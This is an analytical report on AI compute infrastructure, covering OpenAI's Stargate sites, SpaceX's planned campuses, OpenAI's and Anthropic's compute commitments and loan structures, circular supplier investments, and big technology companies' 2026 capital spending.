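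Some plans have already slipped. In September 2025, OpenAI said the Lordstown and Milam County sites would reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, or by March 2027, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. But Epoch AI expects Milam County to finish at the end of 2028. In April 2026, it could see only some cleared land at Lordstown, where there is now a ban on future data centres.

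OpenAI has since added two much larger projects. In July 2026, it announced a 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia. In August, it signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is building the campus on the site of a former uranium plant. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts should start operating in 2028 and that construction will run through 2032. A forecast for 2028 that counts the full 10 gigawatts would therefore overstate the campus's capacity by a factor of about 12.

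Much of the financing comes from OpenAI's suppliers and landlords. Oracle carries over $100 billion in debt to fund its part of Stargate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). It also sold $20 billion of new stock in a single quarter in mid-2026. In Ohio, Nvidia is providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Deutscher writes that Nvidia will cover a shortfall of up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site. The size of the guarantee suggests lenders did not consider OpenAI's promise to pay rent sufficient on its own.

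### What is running

Abilene is the only American Stargate site known to be operating. Epoch AI estimates that it had 824 megawatts of IT power on November 1, 2026, enough for just over a million H100-equivalents. The buildings and equipment cost an estimated $31.2 billion, about 6% of the announced $500 billion, though the partners have also spent money on unfinished sites. A 100-day training run on all of Abilene's chips would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, on the same assumptions as before.

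Only three quarters of that capacity is confirmed. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, to its customer (Constellation Research, *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). Epoch AI assumes that the last two opened around November 1 because in March they looked about as finished as an earlier pair had seven months before opening. For the other sites, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed no working capacity in July, and its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* described that site as still under construction in September.

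In April 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of American capacity, originally set for 2029. It had contracted three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The total included signed contracts as well as working machines, since all of OpenAI's working capacity at the end of 2025 came to 1.9 gigawatts. Most of that working capacity was outside Stargate, because Abilene then had only two buildings running, with 206 megawatts.

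### How well outsiders can check

Abilene is a good test of Epoch AI's methods because several kinds of evidence overlap there. Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell chips. At 2,090 watts per chip, the chips in one building need about 104 megawatts, and Crusoe separately reported 103. Epoch also collected six estimates of a building's total power, based on substations, cooling units, gas turbines and company statements, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. It settled on 147. Eight such buildings draw about 1.2 gigawatts, which matches the published plan.

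It is harder to tell when a building starts operating, because a finished building looks about the same from above whether or not its chips are running. Epoch AI looks for clues such as parked cars, which are more common at buildings where crews have finished heavy construction. Its April report counted four Abilene buildings as operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which corresponds to only two buildings. Epoch then moved its opening date for the other two to late May.

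Even late May may be slightly early. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous three months, which implies about 69,000 between March and May. If the first two buildings were already full, the next two were still about 31,000 chips short at the end of May. Deliveries over the six months total about 200,000 chips, enough for four more buildings, so Oracle's statement that six were ready by September looks sound.

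Permits are more useful for estimating future dates. Texas developers file expected completion dates with a state agency, and Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing the equipment. The filing for the first Shackelford building lists February 2027, so Epoch expects the building to begin operating in August 2027. Utility contracts show how much power a site can draw and when, and gas turbine permits show the same for sites that generate their own power.

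Where Epoch AI has checked its cooling model against other evidence, the model's estimates have been 77% to 118% of the reference value. The estimates can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a single building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

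None of these methods shows how reliably a site runs. During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to The Information. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, cites that reporting in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

### What OpenAI dropped

In March 2026, news outlets reported that Oracle and OpenAI had cancelled the expansion of the Abilene campus, and later reports called it a pause. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". The companies gave up a proposed lease for another 600 megawatts next to the campus but kept the original eight buildings and the 4.5-gigawatt agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's compute planning, said OpenAI chose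 to put the capacity in other locations, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*.

Press reports blamed failed financing talks and the winter outage. The Information gave another reason, which Tom's Hardware found more convincing: the extra power would have taken about a year to arrive, and by then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, so OpenAI would have opened the new site with outdated hardware. Microsoft later took over the adjacent land for a 900-megawatt project, so the decision moved compute from one company to another without reducing the total.

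OpenAI also paused its British project because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. The British project was small. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* reports that the plan was for 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and up to 31,000 later. Even 31,000 Blackwell chips would need only about 65 megawatts, less than one Abilene building needs.

### What $30 billion buys in Georgia

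OpenAI expects to spend at least $30 billion on its 3.2-gigawatt Georgia project, or about $9.4 billion per gigawatt. That is about a quarter of Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Like the low price quoted for Microsoft's 450-megawatt site, OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips.

The 3.2 gigawatts is total power, because it is what the utility, Georgia Power, will supply. Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, which leaves 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts for the computers. The project then costs $11 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt of IT power, in line with Epoch's $12 billion for construction. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* confirms that the headline figure excludes chips. With servers and networking, the full project would cost about $87 billion to $101 billion at Epoch's prices, roughly three times the headline figure.

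The money will also arrive slowly. Georgia Power plans to add the generating capacity between 2028 and 2032, according to Inc. Russia.

Cost comparisons also depend on whether the figures include a power plant. Cleanview puts an empty data centre with a power connection at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive has said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants. In Georgia the utility will provide the power, so OpenAI's $30 billion doesn't include the cost of a plant.

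### SpaceX's two campuses

SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026, announced in November that it would invest more than $74 billion in two computing campuses, according to *SpaceX plans over $74B investment in Arizona, Texas*. Judging by the same division, the two parts of this sum probably cover different things.

| Plan | Announced sum | Total power | Sum per gigawatt | What it probably covers |
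|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Georgia | At least $30 billion | 3.2 gigawatts | $9 billion | Land and buildings |
| SpaceX, Arizona | About $50 billion | Up to 6 gigawatts | $8 billion | Buildings for the full site, or a complete first phase |
| SpaceX, Starbase in Texas | Over $24 billion | 0.75 gigawatts permitted | $32 billion | Buildings, gas plant and many of the chips |

The Texas site has a state permit for 35 gas turbines totaling 750 megawatts, according to UA.News' *SpaceX plans to invest more than $74 billion in US AI centers*. At Crusoe's rate, the buildings and gas plant would cost about $14 billion. The remaining $10 billion would pay for a large share of the chips, unless SpaceX intends to add turbines later.

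The Arizona campus would have up to nine buildings in four phases of about 1.5 gigawatts each, according to MeteoWeb's *SpaceX punta sull'Arizona* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, all six gigawatts would cost $180 billion with chips, far more than the announced $50 billion. A single phase would cost $45 billion. SpaceX may be leaving out the chips or counting only the first phase.

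The Arizona project was also still at the announcement stage at the end of November. SpaceX told residents it expected to start building in spring 2027 if it got all its permits, according to *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*. The county's planning commission scheduled a vote for December 9, and Arizona's attorney general asked it to wait for state and federal reviews. The state utility regulator must separately approve the electricity agreements.

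The campus's power source is unclear. SpaceX says it will not build a gas plant at the site and will buy electricity from across the Southwest. But KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026) reports that the campus would rely on gas turbines until the local utility could supply six gigawatts. The nearby Apache power station produces about a tenth of what the full campus could need.

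### Power, permits and voters

Developers build their own power plants mainly because grid connections take so long. In Northern Virginia the wait grew from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped taking requests, according to Cleanview. Conventional gas turbines also took up to seven years to arrive, so Crusoe bought turbines derived from aircraft engines. At Shackelford, Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines.

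On-site generation has not clearly saved time. Crusoe finished the first two Abilene buildings unusually fast, but later ones fell behind schedule. Amazon started building a larger, grid-powered site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first in November, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 and Abilene. This one comparison can't settle which approach is faster, because Amazon may have had a better place in the queue for a grid connection. On-site generation also needs permits and fuel. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked a pipeline meant to bring gas to the Stargate site there.

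Local opposition is a growing problem for developers. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* reports that voters across the country backed limits on data-centre construction in dozens of ballot measures in November. Such limits matter most for sites that still need approval. The pause on data-centre approvals that Texas introduced in 2026 will presumably have little effect on projects already under construction, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. Most of the compute due by 2028 is therefore fairly safe from new restrictions, while plans for 2030 and later are more exposed.

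Two days after the November vote, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its projects need, to provide financial guarantees in case it cancels them, and to publish figures on power and water use. It also said it would stop relying on non-disclosure agreements, which have kept many data-centre deals secret. These promises apply to campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, so they would not automatically cover Abilene or the Ohio campus, where it is a tenant.

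SpaceX has offered Arizona residents similar assurances, saying it will pay for its own electricity and spend $3.6 billion on grid upgrades. It first said the project could cut local customers' bills by up to 20% and later raised that to 40%, but the state regulator has to approve most rate changes. SpaceX also promises dry cooling and no industrial use of groundwater. Dry cooling saves water at the site but uses more electricity, and power plants often need water too. If a site with six gigawatts of total power needed 1.4 watts per watt of computing instead of 1.2, the power available to the chips would fall from 5 gigawatts to 4.3.

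## OpenAI and Anthropic: what a compute commitment means

OpenAI's Stargate leases are part of a much larger set of commitments to rent or buy compute. Press reports between October 2025 and September 2026 put the total at $600 billion to $1.4 trillion. Some of these figures are estimates of what the sites and chips cost to build, while others are projections of what OpenAI itself will pay by 2030. Changes in the reported total therefore don't reliably show whether OpenAI's plans were growing or shrinking.

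### Five totals for OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave covered more than 20 gigawatts. The Decoder reported that this came to about $1 trillion, at the $50 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's executives assumed. By November, Altman cited $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts.

The next three figures came from OpenAI's dealings with investors. In February 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending through 2030, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). In July, a person with knowledge of its projections put the sum at about $750 billion, an increase that Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* attributes to new agreements with cloud companies. In September, the Financial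 Times described a presentation with a figure of $856 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

| Total | Reported | Source | Years | What it counts | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 trillion | October 2025 | Financial Times, via The Decoder | No end date | Estimated cost of over 20 gigawatts, including chips | Signed deals, some conditional |
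| $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Altman's public statement; Business Standard repeats the sum | About eight years from November 2025 | Estimated cost of 30 gigawatts | Altman called it a commitment, but terms vary by deal |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | One unnamed person, via Business Standard | Through 2030 | OpenAI's compute spending | A target |
| About $750 billion | July 2026 | One unnamed person, via Mint | Through 2030 | OpenAI's spending on computing power | A projection |
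| $856 billion | September 2026 | Presentation seen by the Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware | 2026–2030 | OpenAI's spending on compute and infrastructure | A projection |

The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may partly reflect a cut in OpenAI's plans. But the larger figure also includes buildings and chips that landlords will pay for and that OpenAI will still be renting after 2030.

The difference between the $750 billion and $856 billion figures may not reflect an increase. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, dates the presentation with the $856 billion figure to July, the same month as the $750 billion report. The larger figure probably includes infrastructure that the smaller one leaves out.

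None of the last three totals is a sum of signed contracts. In November 2026, the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimated that OpenAI's disclosed deals would cost it $614 billion by 2030 if they all went to plan (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). That leaves about $240 billion of the $856 billion for contracts that OpenAI has not disclosed or has not yet signed.

### What OpenAI pays now

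OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it keeps to the $856 billion projection, it will spend an average of about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, four times as much as in 2026.

OpenAI's 2025 bill also provides a price per gigawatt for converting these totals into capacity. The company's data-centre power grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts that year. If it grew steadily, OpenAI had 1.25 gigawatts on average and paid about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt costs its owner $8.5 billion a year. OpenAI would be expected to pay more than that, because the cloud companies that own the capacity want a profit. The 2026 numbers give almost the same price if capacity reaches the 5 to 6 gigawatts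 that outside forecasters expect by December.

OpenAI has forecast internally that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it has 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 12 a year later, and each gigawatt costs $13 billion a year, then staying at 12 until the end of 2030 would bring the total cost from 2026 on to about $630 billion, close to the February target. With $856 billion, OpenAI could keep growing to roughly 24 gigawatts by then. Newer chips will probably raise the price of a gigawatt, so both power figures may be too high, but those chips also do more work per watt.

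### The deals of 2025, supplier by supplier

The venture investor Tunguz added up OpenAI's 2025 deals with seven suppliers and got $1.15 trillion, to be spent between 2025 and 2035.

| Supplier | Value | What OpenAI gets | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350 billion | 10 gigawatts of custom chips | Estimate at $35 billion per gigawatt, since the terms are secret |
| Oracle | $300 billion | Cloud computing, at $60 billion a year for five years | Contract |
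| Microsoft | $250 billion | Cloud computing | Contract of undisclosed length |
| Nvidia | $100 billion | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | The most that Nvidia would invest in OpenAI |
| AMD | $90 billion | 6 gigawatts of chips | AMD's potential revenue |
| Amazon | $38 billion | Cloud computing for seven years | Contract |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Use of data centres through 2029 | Upper limit of the contracts |

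These values should not be added together. The three chip deals work out at $35 billion, $10 billion and $15 billion per gigawatt, a range much too wide to reflect differences in price. The Nvidia entry is money that Nvidia might pay to OpenAI, whereas ten gigawatts of servers and networking would cost OpenAI, or the companies it rents from, about $260 billion at Epoch's prices. Other entries probably overlap. The sites that Oracle rents to OpenAI are full of Nvidia chips, so the same chip can count both as an Nvidia purchase and as part of the rent OpenAI pays Oracle.

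Oracle's $60 billion a year is double the $30 billion that the Wall Street Journal first reported for 4.5 gigawatts. If both figures are for the same capacity, OpenAI will pay about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, the same as its average for 2025, and Oracle's profit margin is wider than it would be at $30 billion.

Tunguz also guessed when the money would fall due, with about $650 billion due by 2030, close to Bernstein's later estimate. His figures for single years were much less accurate. He had OpenAI paying these suppliers $6 billion in 2025 and $14 billion in 2026. The actual figure for 2025 was $16 billion, and the expected figure for 2026 is $50 billion. Older contracts explain some of the gap, and Tunguz allowed for errors of 30% to 50%, but a forecaster can't work out from a headline total how much compute OpenAI will have in a given year.

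The contracts have also changed since. Bernstein now puts the Amazon agreement at $138 billion. It points out that CoreWeave's $22.4 billion is a ceiling and guarantees no revenue. It also notes that OpenAI's cloud bills start only when a supplier delivers working capacity, so a year's delay in opening a data centre would postpone payment by a year.

### When a supplier funds its customer

Several of OpenAI's suppliers also give it money or shares, in deals that critics call circular. Nvidia, for example, said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI rolled out 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

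Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI shares and OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia chips. OpenAI reports $10 billion of new funding and Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales, so a tally of AI investment that includes both comes to $20 billion, even though no money has come in from outside. In effect, Nvidia has swapped chips for shares, and because it sells chips for more than they cost to make, it got the shares at a discount. If OpenAI rents the chips through a cloud company, the same equipment appears a third time, in the cloud company's capital spending.

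The chips in this example are real, so counting chips or gigawatts gives the right answer, but counting dollars is misleading. The deals also weaken one of the usual signs of demand, which is customer spending. A customer who pays from its own earnings shows that computing power is worth the price to its users, but one who pays with the seller's money shows mainly that the seller expects it to be.

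AMD pays in its own shares, through warrants that give OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of them at one cent each. Buying them all would cost OpenAI $1.6 million and give it about a tenth of the company. OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for AMD's chips, and it gets more for them if AMD's share price rises. News of the deal added about $63 billion to AMD's market value, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment*. A tenth of that gain is about $6 billion, or 7% of the price of the chips.

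Circular investment by two suppliers, Nvidia and Amazon, accounts for about two thirds of the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. In February, Nvidia was close to completing a $30 billion investment, well short of the $100 billion maximum. Amazon, which also sells OpenAI computing power, committed $50 billion.

Anthropic has similar ties. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are also investors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon has also given Anthropic a line of credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of them in a private sale, about a quarter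 of the $107.3 billion raised, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

These stakes also affect the suppliers' reported profits. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion because its Anthropic stake had become more valuable, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Amazon had sold none of the stake, and the gain would reverse if Anthropic's value fell. Microsoft's profit for the same quarter was $3.1 billion lower because it had to record part of OpenAI's losses.

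### How Anthropic financed $50 billion of compute

Outsiders can trace the money behind Anthropic's $50 billion programme of November 2025 much further than the money behind OpenAI's totals. Epoch AI found two sets of loans, $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for buildings, and identified the borrower and the collateral for each.

The chips are Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Broadcom helps design and supply. AI XPV Platform, a separate company that exists only for this transaction, borrows the $34.5 billion from investors led by Apollo-managed funds. It buys more than a gigawatt of TPU racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

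The investors hand over the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027, so the debt never runs far ahead of the equipment that secures it. The loan has three classes:

| Class | Amount | Yearly interest | Broadcom guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
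| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to A1 and A2 investors first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Class B investors get whatever is left.

Lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more on B than on A2, which reflects how they price the risk of Anthropic itself. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's guarantee saves Anthropic less than that, because A2 investors are repaid first and would accept a lower rate than B investors even without it. Repaying the whole loan in five equal yearly payments, at an average rate of about 6%, would take about $8 billion a year.

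Different borrowers finance the buildings. At each of five sites, a project company borrows to build the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the space to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The last column of the table shows the debt per unit of IT power.

| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
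|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 megawatts | $3.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 megawatts | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 megawatts | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 megawatts | $3.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 megawatts | $5.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
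| Total | | 1.43 gigawatts | $15.2 billion | $10.6 billion |

The average of $10.6 billion is a little below Epoch's figure of $12 billion to build a typical gigawatt. Debt understates cost because developers usually put in some of their own money, which probably also explains part of the spread between sites.

Adding the chips gives a range for the full cost per gigawatt, because the public description gives the amount of TPU capacity only as "more than 1 GW". If the $34.5 billion buys exactly one gigawatt of TPUs, a finished gigawatt costs about $45 billion. If it buys enough to fill all 1.43 gigawatts, a finished gigawatt costs about $35 billion. Both estimates are close to Epoch's $38 billion and below OpenAI's $50 billion, and both are based on loans that investors have agreed to make.

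### Anthropic's other commitments

The $50 billion programme is now a small part of what Anthropic has promised to pay. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Because Anthropic is leasing, other companies will report nearly all the capex that its plans require.

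Published totals differ for Anthropic too. Reuters' figure of at least $518 billion came from an early confidential prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the public version left the total blank in October 2026, and that MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion by adding possible spending to firm commitments. In November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That sum excludes $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips and over $20 billion for AMD's, because those deals have no fixed amounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A later version of the prospectus lists $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

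The table lists the largest contracts. The terms come from Tom's Hardware, and the Google amount is the updated one in Hindustan Times.

| Partner | Amount | Term | If Anthropic wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161 billion in rent | Five-year leases | It still owes the rent |
| Google | About $121 billion | To 2033 | It still owes the minimum |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | It can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
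| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To 2036 | It still owes the minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To 2033 | It still owes the minimum, except for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | It pays only for capacity that Nscale delivers |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion can lapse if Lambda fails to secure a building |

The Broadcom leases probably include the racks in the $34.5 billion loan, so the two sums shouldn't be added. Anthropic has promised Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $437 billion, which it owes almost regardless of how much compute it uses. OpenAI's projections contain no comparable public figure.

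### Renting Colossus 1

The SpaceX contract began as an agreement to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The original price of $1.25 billion a month would have come to about $45 billion by May 2029, according to InterCapital. The prospectus now gives a maximum of $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, which it expects to do in December 2026.

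Anthropic seems to have paid a high price to get compute quickly. If the original $15 billion a year had covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would have paid about $5.70 per hour for each H100-equivalent, roughly two to four times the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI used to estimate the cost of GPT-4.5. To bring the price down to $3, Colossus 2 would have had to supply another 270,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also suspected that Anthropic paid a large premium.

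Anthropic got this capacity without waiting for construction, but it could also lose it quickly. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice once the first fixed periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March, it would owe about $9 billion more, a small fraction of the $120.5 billion. SpaceX could take the machines back for its own models, so a forecast of Anthropic's compute in 2028 should not treat them as secure.

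### Anthropic's bill in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. From July to September 2026, it spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The nine-month figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* are consistent with that amount. Compute expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier, which implies a nine-month total of $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion spent in the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

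In one quarter, Anthropic spent more on compute than in the previous six months, though less than OpenAI's $50 billion, which averages $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion. Customers wanted more than its long-term contracts could supply, so it bought $5 billion of capacity on short contracts at much higher prices. It called this a primary reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Critics of the big commitments tend to leave out this cost of committing too little.

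### Can the labs pay?

In October 2025, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, told the Financial Times that "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments." OpenAI had about $12 billion in annual revenue and could lose about $10 billion that year. Goldman Sachs warned that OpenAI's own cash flow covered only a small part of its spending, and the rating agency Moody's raised concerns about Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Altman answered that OpenAI was betting on steep revenue growth and that plenty of people would buy its shares.

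OpenAI's projections support Luria's premise that the company can't yet cover its costs. From 2026 through 2030, it expects $840 billion of revenue, $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, and $262 billion of other spending. Investors or lenders would have to fund the $278 billion shortfall. The $122 billion it raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028. Mint reports that Sam Altman and his finance chief, Sarah Friar, have disagreed over the cloud spending.

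Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' compute. Lenders will pay for a lab's chips if the lab commits to renting them long-term, especially if a richer supplier shares the risk. Much of the lending for Anthropic's programme came before its revenue rose sharply, and Broadcom did not guarantee $4.5 billion of the chip loan. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone now want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, with OpenAI among the tenants.

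The evidence is good for deals of about this size. It is weaker for 20 gigawatts, because almost all the money depended on a guarantor. Google guarantees the building loans and Broadcom guarantees 87% of the chip loan, which leaves about 9% of the total without a supplier's guarantee. If chips for 20 gigawatts cost as much per gigawatt as those for the first, the loans would come to about $690 billion, and the same guarantee would expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion. Rent payments reduce that exposure over time, and lenders may ask for less protection once they have seen a few years of payments. But somebody still has to persuade them to lend, and if a supplier guarantees too much, lenders will start to doubt that it can pay.

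Luria and Epoch AI mostly address different questions. Luria considered whether OpenAI could pay a trillion dollars from what it earned, which it clearly couldn't. Epoch's question was whether a lab with fast-growing revenue could get the next few gigawatts built, and Anthropic did. Neither analysis shows whether revenue will grow fast enough to pay the rent in 2029.

Anthropic is in a stronger position for the next few years. It had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months. TheZvi notes that it had raised $141 billion by June and still had most of it. With the proceeds of the share sale, its cash could cover about half of the commitments due through 2030, even if the business generated no cash. But the other half is more than $200 billion, and the Seaport Research analyst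 Jay Goldberg thinks Anthropic could be profitable for only a quarter or two before losses return.

### If revenue falls short

OpenAI's plan needs revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. If revenue grew 50% a year instead, which would still be very fast for a company of that size, it would total $475 billion over the five years. If spending stayed the same, the gap would widen from $278 billion to about $640 billion.

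Spending would probably fall. OpenAI would delay or drop unfinished sites, as it did with the extra 600 megawatts at Abilene, and would never start paying cloud bills for them. Landlords and their lenders would take much of the loss. Bernstein sees little near-term danger for the largest cloud companies, which have other customers, but more for specialised providers that borrow at high rates and depend on renewals from tenants.

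The circular deals would make a downturn worse. Nvidia's investment depends on OpenAI installing Nvidia systems, so that funding would fall as the rollout slowed. If OpenAI bought fewer chips, AMD's shares would probably fall, and OpenAI would get less for its AMD warrants just when it needed the cash.

Anthropic would have less room to delay. Ending the SpaceX rental would save about $37 billion a year at the full rate, but Anthropic would still owe most of its other rent and minimum payments. If it stopped paying for the TPUs while all $34.5 billion of debt was outstanding, and the racks sold for 40% of that sum, the sale would bring in $13.8 billion. Broadcom would owe the A1 and A2 investors the remaining $16.2 billion of their $30 billion, and the class B investors would get nothing from the sale. A price that low is plausible because whatever cut Anthropic's revenue would probably also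 have cut other companies' demand for chips.

At the data centres, Google could pay Fluidstack's missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. At Lake Mariner, that protection starts only when the lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. The Lake Mariner lease lasts ten years but the chip lease lasts only five, so even if Anthropic pays for every rack in full, someone will have to install new equipment there around 2031, or the lenders will be relying on a tenant with no chips to run.

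## Big technology companies' capital spending and how long compute can keep growing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies that build for many customers, so the labs' growth depends on what those companies spend. The three largest American cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, report their capital spending every quarter. So does Meta, which builds mainly for itself but competes for the same chips.

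The four companies together spent about $250 billion in 2024 and, according to Tom's Hardware, $410 billion in 2025. For 2026 they expect $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Spending grew 64% in 2025 and would grow about 78% in 2026.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
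|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | +84% | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

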